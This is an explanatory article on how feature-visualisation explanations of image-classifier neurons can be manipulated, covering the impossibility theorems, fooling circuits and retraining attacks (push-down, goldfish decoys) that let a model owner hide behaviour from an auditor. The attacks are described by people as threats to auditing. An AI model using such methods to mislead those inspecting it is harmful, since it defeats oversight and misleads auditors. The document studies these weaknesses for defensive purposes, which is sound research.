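# Robustness of feature-visualisation explanations to deliberate model modification

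## Explaining a neuron by what activates it most

An image classifier is a neural network that turns the pixels of a picture into a score for each class it can recognise. It computes these scores using thousands of small units called neurons. Training sets the neurons' weights and no engineer assigns them roles, so people have to find out afterwards what a neuron responds to. Feature visualisation, a common method, explains a neuron by showing the picture that activates it most, either a real photograph or an image built by an optimisation procedure. Since 2023, researchers have shown that someone who can alter the network can also alter these pictures, in some cases to a picture they choose, while the network still classifies photographs nearly as before. The finding matters most to people who have to judge a network that somebody else trained.

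### Units and features

The smallest thing to explain is a single neuron. In a fully connected layer it computes

u(x) = ReLU(w · x + b),

a weighted sum of the layer's inputs x plus a constant b, where the function ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. A convolutional layer works a little differently: it slides a small filter across the whole picture, applies the same weights at every position, and so produces a grid of responses, which is a channel. To treat a channel as one number, researchers average the grid or take its largest value; Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022), in *DORA*, note that this choice depends on the purpose of the analysis and leaves the network itself alone. The word "unit" covers both cases, a single neuron and a single channel, and Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, use it in that sense.

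Units in the last layer are a convenient special case because training ties each one to a single class, such as "feather", which makes it clear what an accurate explanation should show. For this reason, Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, focused their main experiments on these units.

Further inside a network, units correspond less neatly to one thing. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, show a unit in the classifier GoogLeNet (also known as Inception-V1) that responds to the faces of cats and foxes and also to car bodies. Researchers therefore study combinations of units as well. If a layer has 512 units, its response to an image x is a list of 512 numbers, g(x), which is a point in a 512-dimensional activation space. A feature is a direction v in that space, and its value for the image is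 the scalar product

f(x) = v · g(x).

If v has a 1 in one place and zeros elsewhere, f is a single unit. If v has a 1 in two places, f is the sum of two units. Olah and colleagues added a "black and white" unit to a "mosaic" unit and got a black-and-white mosaic. They also tried random directions, which often looked interpretable, though less often than single units did.

### Real images and synthetic ones

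Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) named activation maximisation in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. They suggested that the input to which a unit responds most "could be a good first-order representation of what a unit is doing". Geirhos and colleagues later proved that, without strong assumptions, a function's peak reveals very little about the rest of the function. Some researchers use "activation maximisation" only for synthetic images, but in its broad sense the term covers any explanation by the most activating input, real or synthetic.

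The simpler form is to run every picture in a dataset through the network, sort the pictures by the unit's activation and show the top images, commonly nine. The top images can reveal things about a unit that its class label does not. When Bykov and colleagues sorted ImageNet validation photographs by the "Siberian husky" output of a small classifier, the strongest activation came from a picture of the class "dogsled", and pictures with snowy backgrounds also scored high, which suggests that the unit had partly learned to respond to snow. But a photograph contains many things. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, give the example of a bird on a branch, where the picture alone does not show whether the unit responds to the bird or the branch. The dataset may also lack the most informative images.

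The other form builds the image from scratch. A network's activations are differentiable with respect to its input, so for any picture one can compute how the unit's activation would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. Erhan and colleagues started from random pixel values, moved the whole image a small step in the direction that raised the activation, rescaled it to the average norm of the dataset's examples, and repeated this until the activation stopped rising by much. In the notation of Nguyen and colleagues the step is

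xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε · ∂a(xₜ)/∂xₜ,

where a is the unit's activation and ε the step size. It is ordinary training turned around: the weights stay frozen and the picture changes. Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starts per unit, on networks for handwritten digits and for small patches of natural images, and to their surprise most starts ended in roughly the same pattern. That made it reasonable to treat the result as a property of the unit and not of the starting point.

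On larger networks, the basic procedure produces high-frequency noise that activates the unit strongly but means nothing to a person. Nguyen and colleagues show one such image, which the classifier CaffeNet labels "bell pepper" although nobody would see a pepper in it. Olah and colleagues trace part of the problem to strided convolutions and pooling, which shrink the network's grids of responses and leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient. Most of the technical work since 2009 has gone into suppressing this noise, and two remedies became standard.

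One method has the optimiser adjust Fourier coefficients q instead of pixels. These coefficients are the strengths of the coarse and fine waves that add up to the image η(q), scaled so that every frequency has equal energy. A further transformation removes the correlations between colours. Together, these changes alter which direction is steepest, and so can change which of the many peaks in the unit's activation the optimiser reaches, although the peaks themselves stay in place.

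The other remedy is to disturb the image at random before each step by shifting, resizing and rotating it a little. A noise pattern that works only when every pixel sits in its exact place loses its effect after a shift of a few pixels, whereas an eye or a patch of fur does not. Bareeva and colleagues write the full update as

qᵢ₊₁ = qᵢ + ε · ∇f(r(η(qᵢ))),

where r is the random disturbance and the gradient is with respect to q. The settings that Olah and colleagues published are quite specific: 2,560 steps with the optimiser Adam at a learning rate of 0.05, and at each step a shift of up to 16 pixels, a rescaling by at most 5 per cent, a rotation of at most 5 degrees and a second shift of up to 8 pixels. They also released their code.

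A third approach uses a separately trained generator network to draw the image, so the optimiser searches only among pictures the generator can produce. The results look far more natural, but Nguyen et al. and Olah et al. both concede that it is then hard to tell whether a detail comes from the network under study or from the generator.

### What people use it for

Researchers often use these visualisations to explore a model, but some uses come close to inspection, with the images serving as evidence of a fault. Nguyen and colleagues trained CaffeNet on photographs with their colour channels in the wrong order, a bug that accuracy figures might never expose, and the synthetic visualisations had the wrong colours too. They also synthesised images to make a captioning model output "A bird is sitting on a branch", and the images showed branches but no bird. They confirmed the fault by editing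 the bird out of a real photograph and finding that the model's caption still included one. Bareeva and colleagues cite work in which activation maximisation helped to find neurons linked to undesirable behaviour and to detect backdoors, which are hidden triggers that somebody has planted in a model.

Nguyen and colleagues suggested building feature visualisation into "testbeds for AI applications", and Geirhos and colleagues cite a 2020 report by Brundage and colleagues on verifiable claims in AI development as another proposal to use it for auditing. Nguyen and colleagues' suggestion is half a sentence in a list of future directions, and neither proposal shows that any regulator relies on the method. Geirhos and colleagues say they do not know whether the audit scenario could become realistic. It is still worth studying, because a method should withstand manipulation by someone with a stake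 in the result before anyone uses it to certify a model.

### Who is trying to fool whom

Geirhos and colleagues imagine a startup that wants to hide some aspect of its model from an outside auditor, such as a regulator. The startup may change the model in any way, by adjusting its weights or adding parts to its architecture. The auditor receives the whole model and runs a fixed visualisation method on it. The startup knows the method but cannot change its settings or choose the random image it starts from. Bareeva and colleagues assume only that their attacker knows the distribution of those starting images, a mild assumption when the standard method and its code are public.

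Full access puts the auditor in a strong position only if they use all of it. The attacks work against an auditor who runs one known method and believes the result. In this scenario, the auditor could also look at the images that most activate a neuron, or check the architecture for odd additions.

The owner must first remove the old explanation. For a unit that detects assault rifles, an example Bareeva and colleagues use, the manipulation fails if a rifle is still recognisable in the visualisation. The owner may also want a particular picture, the target image, to appear instead, though a vague and harmless pattern may be enough for concealment. The model must also behave as it did before, since otherwise its users would notice and the owner would lose the behaviour they wanted to hide. If the owner retrains the model, these demands become two terms in the training objective: a manipulation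 loss, which changes the explanation, and a preservation loss, which keeps the model's outputs or activations the same.

Geirhos and colleagues turn this into a test of the method. They call a visualisation method unreliable if somebody can change a unit's visualisation without changing the unit's behaviour on relevant test data. Their formal version instead calls a method unreliable if there exist two units u and v with the same visualisation, m(u) = m(v), but different behaviour. An auditor has reason to worry about both cases, because either could lead them to misjudge what a unit does. Both versions leave open what counts as "behaviour" and which data are "relevant", and whether a method is judged unreliable depends heavily on those choices.

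Modifying a model differs from the better-known attack of perturbing an input. An adversarial example is a picture with small changes, often too small to see, that make an unaltered model misclassify it. A related attack changes the explanation of the classification but leaves the classification the same. Each of these attacks affects one picture. Synthetic feature visualisation generates its own picture, so an attacker has to alter the model instead, and a single alteration affects every later run of the method on that unit.

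The idea of altering a model to deceive its examiners predates the attacks on feature visualisation and began with attribution methods, which explain a single decision by scoring how much each part of the input contributed, often as a heatmap. Babadi and Karimipour (2026) recount in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* that Heo, Joo and Moon trained models in 2019 to give misleading heatmaps under methods such as Grad-CAM. They also recount that in 2020 Slack and colleagues dictated the output of LIME and SHAP, two widely used attribution methods, by putting a wrapper around a model. Geirhos and colleagues place the 2020 work of Anders and colleagues under "fairwashing", the hiding of a model's bias. They explain that if a model exploits a protected attribute such as gender, its owner has an incentive to hide the bias because removing it would reduce performance. Babadi and Karimipour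 alter the input rather than the model. They perturb a photograph so that the heatmap of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, moves to an irrelevant region while the predicted label stays the same. On ImageNet, no class probability moved by more than 0.004, while the overlap between the strongest regions of the old and new heatmaps fell to between 0.45 and 0.55, where 1 would mean no movement. The effect was much weaker on the photographs of Flickr30k, where the overlap stayed between 0.73 and 0.87.

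### How to measure a changed explanation

Two scores are commonly used to quantify how closely a manipulated visualisation resembles its target. CLIP similarity measures closeness in meaning. CLIP converts an image or a piece of text into a vector, and the similarity of two items is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Bareeva and colleagues use it to compare the manipulated visualisation with the target image, with a description of the target, and with a description of what the unit really detects. A successful attack should raise the first two scores and lower the third. No fixed value marks success, so the scores can only be interpreted by comparing them with those of the unaltered model. LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) measures visual resemblance by comparing a trained network's internal responses to two images, and lower values mean the images are more alike.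 Photographs of two different dogs in different poses may have a high CLIP similarity but also a high LPIPS score, because they show the same kind of thing but look different.

Two other measures concern the unit's behaviour on real images. One is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which measures how well a unit's activation separates images of one class from all others. It is the probability that the unit responds more strongly to a random image of the class than to a random image from outside it. A perfect detector scores 1.0 and random guessing scores 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the activations, so doubling every activation would not change the score.

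Kendall rank correlation compares two orderings of the same images, for instance by a unit's activation before and after an alteration. It takes every pair of images, counts the pairs that keep their order (C) and those that swap (D), and, if there are no ties, equals

τ = (C − D) / (C + D).

Kendall's τ runs from 1 for identical orderings to −1 for reversed ones. Because it weights all pairs equally, it barely changes when the top few images are replaced. If an alteration moved a unit's top nine images to the bottom of a ranking of 50,000 and left the rest in order, every image an auditor looks at would be different, but τ would still be about 0.999.

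## Why the explanation can change while the behaviour does not

A visualisation shows the input at which a unit's activation peaks, which reveals little about the unit's activation on other inputs. Synthetic visualisations are also very unlike photographs, so a model's owner can change how the unit responds to such pictures without changing how it responds to photographs. Attacks on synthetic visualisations exploit both weaknesses, while attacks on top images need only the first.

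### Two units with the same peak

Suppose an image were a single number x between 0 and 1. One unit computes f(x) = x. Another unit, f′, rises linearly from 0 at x = 0 to 0.01 at x = 0.99, then climbs steeply to 1 at x = 1. Both units have their minimum at x = 0 and their maximum at x = 1, with the same values there, so a method that shows the most and least activating inputs gives the same pictures for both. Yet at x = 0.9, f is 0.9 and f′ is about 0.009. Averaged over the interval, f is 0.5 and f′ is 0.01.

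Geirhos and colleagues define unreliability both in a formula and in words. The formula describes this failure, and the words describe the reverse. As an example of the reverse, suppose that all real images lie between 0.2 and 0.8, and let a unit g equal x in this range, 1 − 4x below it and 0.8 above it. On real images g and f agree exactly, but f peaks at 1 and g peaks at 0, so the explanation has moved to the opposite end of the input space. An optimiser finds the new peak only if it starts below 0.2, so the source of the starting images matters to an attacker.

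A single modification can change a unit's visualisation without changing its behaviour, and also give it the same visualisation as a unit that behaves differently. Geirhos and colleagues did this with a fooling circuit, a set of added units that passes on one detector's response to photographs and another detector's response to synthetic images. Their altered feather detector still responds to feathers, but its visualisation now shows the same donut as that of the genuine donut detector.

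Nearly every explanation fails the formula if it is taken literally, because any summary that leaves something out will be the same for some pair of different units. The definition in words is more useful. But if "behaviour" means the unit's activation on each test image, the top images from that test set cannot change, since their order depends only on those activations. An attack that changes the top images must therefore preserve something looser, such as the network's final classifications.

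### The impossibility theorems

Geirhos and colleagues ask how well somebody could predict a unit's activation on a new image from its visualisation. Their set-up is generous to the auditor. A real optimiser finds the peak only approximately, but here the auditor receives the exact location p of the minimum, the exact location q of the maximum, and the activations α and β at those two points:

Φ(f) = (p, q, α, β).

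An image is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, and activations also lie between 0 and 1. A decoder D is any rule, whether an algorithm or a person's judgement, that predicts the whole function from these four items, written f̂ = D(Φ(f)). The error is the largest gap between f̂ and f over all possible inputs.

Proposition 1 sets a baseline. There is a decoder such that, for every f,

max |f(x) − f̂(x)| ≤ (β − α)/2.

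This decoder guesses the halfway value (α + β)/2 for every image. It uses the two activation values and ignores the pictures completely.

By Theorem 1, no decoder can guarantee a smaller error. For every decoder and every function f in a given class, the class contains a function f′ with Φ(f′) = Φ(f) and

max |f′(x) − f̂(x)| ≥ (β − α)/2.

The theorem covers arbitrary functions, neural networks, and networks that minimise the average error on some distribution of training data. It also covers piecewise affine functions, whose graphs consist of flat pieces, and monotonic functions, which never change direction.

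The proof uses two functions that both have their minimum at 0 and their maximum at 1. One stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then rises to 1, while the other rises to 1 by x = 0.5 and stays there. The decoder receives the same information about both, so it makes the same prediction. The functions differ by 1 at x = 0.5, so the prediction there must be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. A large enough network can compute either function exactly. These functions have flat stretches and so no unique extremes, but that makes little difference to the result. The earlier f and f′ each have a single peak and differ by 0.98 at x = 0.99, which forces an error of at least 0.49.

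Theorem 2 concerns a much easier task. The auditor now only has to say whether the activation for a new image is nearer to the maximum or to the minimum, that is, whether it exceeds h = (α + β)/2. For every decoder and every f in the class that is not constant, there is still an f′ with the same Φ and some input x for which the answer is wrong:

1[f′(x) > h] ≠ 1[f̂(x) > h],

where 1[·] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. This theorem also covers convex functions, whose graphs are bowl-shaped.

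Geirhos and colleagues collected these and several related results in a table of function classes, ordered roughly from the weakest assumption about the unit to the strongest.

| What the auditor knows about the unit | Can they predict its activation, exactly or approximately? | Can they tell whether it is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is part of a neural network | No | No |
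| The network minimises average error on some data | No | No |
| Its slope never exceeds a known limit L | No | Only for small L |
| It is piecewise affine | No | No |
| It is monotonic | No | No |
| It is convex | No | No |
| It is affine, with more than one input | No | No |
| It is affine, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

No decoder is guaranteed to be right. A decoder may still be right about many units, but the auditor cannot tell from the visualisation which ones.

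The exceptions show how much an auditor would have to know. An affine function is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. With one input its graph is a straight line, which two points determine. With two inputs, the minimum and maximum may not be enough. If the minimum is 0 at (0, 1) and the maximum is 1 at (1, 0), both x₁ and 1 − x₂ fit, but at (1, 1) x₁ gives 1 and 1 − x₂ gives 0. The "No" in this row is weaker than elsewhere, though. If either extreme lies at (0, 0), for instance, the auditor learns the constant term and can recover the whole function. Geirhos and colleagues point out that the difficulty comes from the limits on pixel values, and that regularisation, an added penalty during the search for the extremes, could remove it.

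A function is called Lipschitz if its slope never exceeds some limit L. In the example on [0, 1], f′ has a slope of 99 near the end, so an auditor who knew that the slope never exceeded 1 could rule it out, leaving f(x) = x as the only candidate. But a limit of 2 allows both functions from the proof of Theorem 1, and the auditor must again guess the halfway value. Convexity helps a little, because a convex function cannot rise above the straight line between its minimum and its maximum. The error that Geirhos and colleagues can prove unavoidable then falls from half the range to a quarter.

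Geirhos and colleagues argue that the same reasoning applies to top images, because two simple functions can share their five or ten highest peaks and still differ greatly near those peaks.

All of these results describe the worst case. The input on which a decoder fails may be a noise pattern that no camera would ever record, and ordinary training may never produce the misleading f′. Geirhos and colleagues concede the point about training, but argue that their counterexamples are very simple functions and that each belongs to a large family of similar ones, so there is no obvious reason why training should avoid them. Estimating how often they occur would require knowing which functions gradient descent tends to learn from realistic data, and they leave this as an open problem.

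An auditor who faces a dishonest model owner should consider the worst case, because the owner chooses the function. But the theorems prove only that a misleading function exists. They do not show whether anyone can find it by altering a large trained network, or how much accuracy the network would lose.

### How an ordinary network processes synthetic images

A 224 by 224 pixel picture in three colours is a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions, and photographs fill very little of that space. Geirhos and colleagues tested whether synthetic visualisations at least affect a network as photographs do. They generated the visualisations from an unmodified Inception-V1 classifier, using the standard method of Olah and colleagues. They chose units in the last layer, where the right answer is known. A good visualisation of the "cat" unit should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers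 as photographs of cats do.

For each layer they recorded all the activations that an image caused, and compared two images by the Spearman rank correlation ρ of these activations. Spearman's ρ, like Kendall's τ, is 1 when two orderings are identical. Two photographs of the same class gave the upper baseline and two photographs of different classes the lower one. They then compared photographs with visualisations of the same class and placed the result between the baselines:

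s = (ρ_vis − ρ_diff) / (ρ_same − ρ_diff).

A value of 1 means that a visualisation resembles a photograph of its class as closely as another photograph of that class does, and 0 means that it is no closer than a photograph of something else. The experiment covered ten randomly chosen classes with ten visualisations each, and left out photographs that the network misclassified. Even so, the comparisons had to be sampled, because comparing all the photographs of different classes would have taken an estimated 1,800 years.

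The similarity s stayed close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network's layers. In many of these layers, photographs of cats were no more similar to cat visualisations than to photographs of flowers, aeroplanes or pizza. Similarity rose in the last third, as expected near a unit whose activation the optimiser had maximised. Cosine similarity and Pearson correlation showed the same pattern. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. They accept that a visualisation may differ from photographs in its edges and textures, but object that the mismatch also occurs in layers that Olah and colleagues describe as responding to parts of objects.

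That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the measurement supports. The correlation treats each position in a channel's grid as a separate value, and the largest layer has 802,816 of them. A visualisation that repeats a cat's eye across the picture could activate the same channels as a photograph of a cat and still correlate poorly with it, because the activity is in different places. The formula also magnifies small differences where the two baselines are close, although Geirhos and colleagues excluded the few layers where the gap was below 0.01. They tested only one network, and they call the check necessary but not sufficient. For example, a visualisation showing a realistic cow on grass would pass the check but mislead viewers if the unit responds to the grass.

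A reviewer asked whether the visualisations fail because they differ from the training data, as many real pictures do. The baselines were therefore recomputed with two other sets of photographs: ImageNet-V2, on which standard models lose roughly 10 to 15 per cent in accuracy, and NINCO, which contains none of the ImageNet classes. Except in the last few layers, same-class photographs from these sets still resembled each other far more than ImageNet photographs resembled visualisations. Either the unfamiliarity of the images is not the cause, or visualisations are much further from ImageNet than NINCO is. In both cases, an attacker can exploit the difference between visualisations and photographs.

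There is other evidence that these images lie far from photographs. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) mapped a ResNet-50 classifier's activations for five dog breeds in the layer before its output. The photographs formed five separate clusters, while the standard visualisations of all five breeds fell on a single point away from every photograph. Such two-dimensional maps distort distances, but the classifier's predictions support the same conclusion. The ResNet-50 assigned only 21.3 per cent of the standard class visualisations to the intended class, even though the optimiser had maximised that class's output. The figure was 15.5 per cent for a DenseNet-121 and 60.1 per cent for a ConvNeXt. Görgün and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and the rates evidently depend heavily on the network.

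Networks can also respond differently to real images and synthetic images that look real. *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* (2026) found that real scenes activated hidden neurons in a convolutional network more strongly than AI-generated scenes did in up to 95.9 per cent of comparisons. By contrast, activation maximisation usually produces synthetic images that activate a unit much more strongly than any photograph does, so this result supports only the broader point that a network's behaviour on real images may not carry over to synthetic ones.

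### How much people learn from the images

Experiments show that visualisations of ordinary networks help people predict what activates a channel, even though a function's peak reveals little about the rest of the function. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues showed participants nine images that strongly activated a channel of Inception-V1 and nine that activated it least. The participants then chose which of two new photographs activated the channel strongly. With synthetic images as the examples, ten participants were correct 82 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. With real photographs, they were correct 92 per cent of the time. In a second experiment with 23 participants, the gap was wider, at 72 per cent with synthetic images and 91 per cent with photographs,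 and experts did no better than lay people.

Borowski and colleagues stress that these figures are an upper bound, because they took the two photographs from opposite extremes of the channel's range. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, set a harder task. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit, made two copies with a square covering a different part of each, and asked participants which copy still activated the unit more. Participants who had seen synthetic visualisations were right 67 per cent of the time. Those shown top images or other kinds of example did about equally well, and those shown no examples still reached 60 per cent. Always choosing the copy that left the main object visible gave 63 per cent. The synthetic images therefore gave a small but real improvement, and Zimmermann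 and colleagues found no evidence that they convey causal information better than simpler alternatives.

Geirhos and colleagues see no contradiction with their theorems. An observer can be right about a particular unit, because the theorems only require that some other unit with the same visualisation would mislead that observer. This defence is correct, but it also means the theorems have little bearing on networks that nobody has deliberately altered. People probably do better than chance because they assume that a unit whose strongest responses are to dog faces will also respond fairly strongly to other dog faces. Ordinary training seems to make that assumption true often enough, but someone who deliberately alters a model can make it false.

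The theory makes one prediction that can be tested on ordinary networks, namely that simpler units should be easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues took 84 units of Inception-V1 for which earlier experiments had measured how well people understood them. They ran the optimiser from each unit's top images and measured how sharply the gradient turned between steps. People understood a unit better when the gradient turned less at the start (Spearman correlation −0.36, p = 0.001). The relation was weaker over all 512 steps, and a second measure, the distance of the path from a straight line, showed no relation (0.02, p = 0.86). Geirhos and colleagues describe the evidence as preliminary.

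Some more recent work finds that visualisations agree with what researchers know by other means. *Probing the Probes* (2025) compared synthetic images with top photographs for directions in activation space that stand for concepts such as "boat" or "horse", and found the patterns consistent when judged by eye. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applied the method to a model that predicts brain activity. For a brain region known to respond to faces, the visualisations looked like faces on repeated runs, though the paper used only five starting points per region. The image with the highest activation was not the clearest face, and the paper recommends choosing examples by inspection instead of by activation. Neither finding conflicts with the theorems, because nobody had altered these models to make their visualisations misleading.

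*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) responds to the criticism, citing Geirhos and colleagues. It attributes the weaknesses of feature visualisation to unrealistic images and to using the method alone, and it recommends combining the method with others. It also warns against treating realism as the goal, because if a model relies on a spurious feature, an informative visualisation may have to look unlike any natural image. This is a fair objection to the layer-by-layer check, in which every departure from photographs counts against the method.

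*VITAL* gives up maximisation, which is one of the routes Geirhos and colleagues suggest, though it is not a direct reply to them. It collects reference photographs for a unit, records how strongly they activate each channel in several earlier layers, and adjusts a synthetic image until its activations have the same distribution. A separate model, CLIP, recognised the intended class in 66.6 per cent of these images for a ResNet-50, compared with 6.7 per cent for standard visualisations and 69.1 per cent for real photographs. Participants in a 58-person study also found *VITAL*'s images easier to understand.

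This narrows the distance between synthetic and real images, at least in the ordinary pretrained networks that Görgün and colleagues tested. It also makes the synthetic image depend on the reference photographs. For units inside the network, these are crops from the images that activate the unit most, so someone who could change a unit's top images could presumably change its *VITAL* visualisation too.

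## Retraining a model to change which real images activate a neuron most

To change a neuron's top images, a model's owner has to change the neuron's responses to real photographs while keeping the model's classifications nearly the same. Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2024) showed in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization* that ordinary retraining can do this. Three of the five researchers, Eickenberg, Belilovsky and Marty, had already introduced an optimisation framework of this kind in *Adversarial Attacks on Feature Visualization Methods*. The retraining doesn't change the architecture, so an auditor won't detect it by inspecting the model's structure.

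The main test case was a version of AlexNet already trained on ImageNet. AlexNet is an image classifier from 2012 with five convolutional layers, conv1 to conv5, followed by fully connected layers. The activation of channel j for an image x, written aⱼ(x), is the sum of the squares of all the values in the channel's grid of responses, so it is never negative.

### The training objective

Retraining adjusts the network's weights θ to minimise a weighted sum of two terms,

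α · M(θ) + (1 − α) · P(θ),

where M is the manipulation loss, P is the preservation loss and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets their relative weight. The preservation loss compares the class probabilities p₀ from the original model with the probabilities p from the altered one, over the training images:

P(θ) = − Σₓ Σ꜀ p₀(c | x) · log p(c | x).

The preservation loss is smallest when the original and altered models give every image the same probabilities. Training one network to imitate another in this way is a common technique called distillation. It does not use the true labels, so the altered model learns the original's mistakes as well as its correct answers. It also does not directly constrain activations inside the network. Bareeva and colleagues object that a later attack, which uses the same kind of preservation loss, may change what the neuron does and not only how it is explained.

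The manipulation loss comes in two main versions. The first, push-down, removes the existing explanation. For each channel j, let Tⱼ be the ten training images that activated it most in the original model. The loss is the sum of the channel's activations on those images,

M(θ) = Σⱼ Σ aⱼ(x*), with x* running over Tⱼ,

and retraining drives it towards zero. Nothing in the formula says which pictures should take the place of the old ones.

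The second version, push-up, puts chosen pictures at the top. The owner picks a set D of decoy images, and the loss compares each decoy x* with each training image x:

M(θ) = Σⱼ Σ Σ max(aⱼ(x) − aⱼ(x*), 0).

If an ordinary photograph activates a channel at 9 and a decoy activates it at 4, that pair adds 5 to the loss. Once the decoy reaches 9, the pair adds nothing, so training on it no longer raises the decoy's activation. The loss reaches zero only when no other training image outranks any decoy in any channel.

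Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023) gave the training settings in an earlier version of the paper, released under the same title. They retrained for two passes through the ImageNet training set, in batches of 256, using Adam with a learning rate of 0.00001. They usually started α at 0.1 and adjusted it during training, halving it if accuracy had dropped by more than 0.5 per cent and doubling it if accuracy had dropped by less than 0.1 per cent. This rule partly explains the small accuracy losses in the results. The experiments measure how much the top images can change when the model's owner accepts an accuracy loss of about half a per cent.

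### One channel or a whole layer

Push-down, which lowers a channel's response to its original top images, has an almost trivial solution for a single channel. If the model's owner sets all the channel's weights to zero, its response to those images is also zero, and the manipulation loss cannot fall any further. When Nanfack and colleagues masked one channel, accuracy fell by only 0.2 per cent. Retraining reduced accuracy by 0.04 per cent and replaced the channel's top images with pictures of quite different things. The Kendall correlation between the old and new orderings of the images was −0.03, so almost nothing remained of the channel's former ranking.

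The same trick fails for a whole layer, because setting all its channels to zero would cut off the later layers' information about the picture and ruin the classifier. Push-up has the same trivial solution, since all pictures tie when every activation is zero, and again only the preservation loss rules it out. The optimiser has to find weights that give every channel new top images while still carrying enough information for the later layers to produce the original predictions. Nanfack and colleagues therefore treated the attack on all channels of a layer at once as the real test.

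The test is less severe than it may sound. AlexNet's conv5 has 256 channels, so with ten images each, the push-down loss uses at most 2,560 of the roughly 1.28 million training images. The preservation loss uses all the training images but depends only on the model's final output.

### How far the top images moved

To measure how much the top images change in meaning, Nanfack and colleagues introduced a score called CLIP-δ, based on CLIP similarity. It needs three averages for each channel: the similarity of the old top images to one another (A), the similarity of the old top images to the new ones (B), and the similarity of the old top images to those of the other channels in the same layer (C). The score is

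CLIP-δ = (A − B) / C.

If A is 0.80, B is 0.65 and C is 0.60, the score is 0.25. A score of 0 means that the new images resemble the old ones as closely as the old ones resemble each other. The score has no fixed maximum. In this example, it would be 0.33 if the new images were as different from the old ones as another channel's images usually are. That figure would differ for a channel with more varied top images.

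The table gives averages over all channels of the attacked layer. The first row is a control in which Nanfack and colleagues retrained AlexNet with α set to zero, so that only the preservation loss was used.

| Layer and attack | CLIP-δ | Kendall correlation | Accuracy afterwards (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet conv5, no attack | 0.001 | 0.969 | 56.5 |
| AlexNet conv1, push-down | 0.043 | 0.682 | 56.1 |
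| AlexNet conv2, push-down | 0.056 | 0.612 | 56.3 |
| AlexNet conv3, push-down | 0.127 | 0.573 | 56.1 |
| AlexNet conv4, push-down | 0.205 | 0.548 | 56.2 |
| AlexNet conv5, push-down | 0.249 | 0.530 | 56.2 |
| AlexNet conv5, push-up | 0.150 | 0.654 | 56.3 |
| EfficientNet layer 7, push-down | 0.262 | 0.503 | 77.5 |

The control shows that retraining by itself changes almost nothing, so the changes in the other rows come from the manipulation loss.

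Three channels of conv5 illustrate the averages. Before push-down, the five strongest images for channel 2 were two mosques, a stupa, a cocktail shaker and a teapot, which share a rounded outline. Afterwards they were binoculars, a tripod, a soap dispenser, a beer bottle and a mortarboard. Channel 170 went from four peacocks and a bell pepper to three green snakes, a tree frog and a police van, so someone might still guess that it responds to green things. Channel 9 went from three terriers, a file and a chest of drawers to barrels, a space heater and a saltshaker. Channel 9 had the highest CLIP-δ of the three, 0.447, and a Kendall correlation of only 0.072.

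Push-down evidently reorders a large part of the dataset, well beyond the few pictures that an auditor sees. The correlations of the first two channels were 0.575 and 0.639, whereas moving only the top images would have left them very close to 1. A correlation of 0.575 means that about 21 per cent of all pairs of images swapped places, compared with under 2 per cent in the control. Nanfack and colleagues understate this change when they call the correlations relatively high and conclude that the order of the images did not change severely and that probably only a subset moved.

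A network cannot easily lower its response to ten particular photographs of peacocks without lowering its response to other peacocks. Nanfack and colleagues checked this on ImageNet's validation images, which were not used in the retraining. For each of ten randomly chosen conv5 channels, at least one of the original top five validation images was no longer in the top five, and for most channels the strongest image was a new one. The attack's effect was therefore not limited to the images in its loss, but it was weaker on the validation images. In a similar sample of channels, all five top training images were replaced for every channel, whereas all five validation images were replaced mainly in channels with a low Kendall correlation and a high CLIP-δ. An auditor using their own photographs would often still see some of the original explanation.

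### Why early layers resist

CLIP-δ rises steadily with depth, from 0.043 at conv1 to 0.249 at conv5, while the Kendall correlation falls. Consistent with this, many of the top images in conv1 and conv2 still show the same colours and textures after the attack. The attack loss fell quickly and almost without interruption for conv4 and conv5, but much less smoothly for the first layers.

Nanfack and colleagues offer two explanations for why early channels are harder to change. The first is that an early layer has few or no layers before it, so the optimiser has fewer weights to work with. A conv1 channel has only one small filter, and if that filter responds less to a blue edge in one photograph, it will respond less to blue edges in all of them. For a conv5 channel, the optimiser can also adjust the four layers before it. The second explanation is that early channels together extract the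 edges, colours and textures that later layers need, and later layers cannot recover this information if it is lost. The preservation loss therefore penalises changes to early channels more heavily.

Both explanations are plausible, but no experiment distinguishes between them. The CLIP measure may also exaggerate the difference between layers. An edge detector's top images may share nothing but an edge, so they may start with little CLIP similarity for an attack to destroy. The Kendall correlation, which does not depend on the images' meaning, shows a smaller difference, with about 16 per cent of pairs swapping places at conv1 and about 24 per cent at conv5.

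### The goldfish decoy

In the push-up attack, Nanfack and colleagues used 100 random photographs of goldfish as decoys and tried to make them the images that most activated every channel in conv5. Before the attack, channel 43 responded most to a daisy, some corn and several small dogs. Afterwards, five of the six images that activated it most were goldfish and the sixth was a wig. Other pictures that share some traits with goldfish also rose in the ranking, so the channels had become somewhat more responsive to goldfish-like pictures in general.

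The retraining partly succeeded. Of ten randomly chosen channels that Nanfack and colleagues show, eight had at least one goldfish image in their top five. Goldfish were the largest group in six channels and took all five places in one. In another set of ten, every channel had at least one goldfish in its top five, on both training and validation images.

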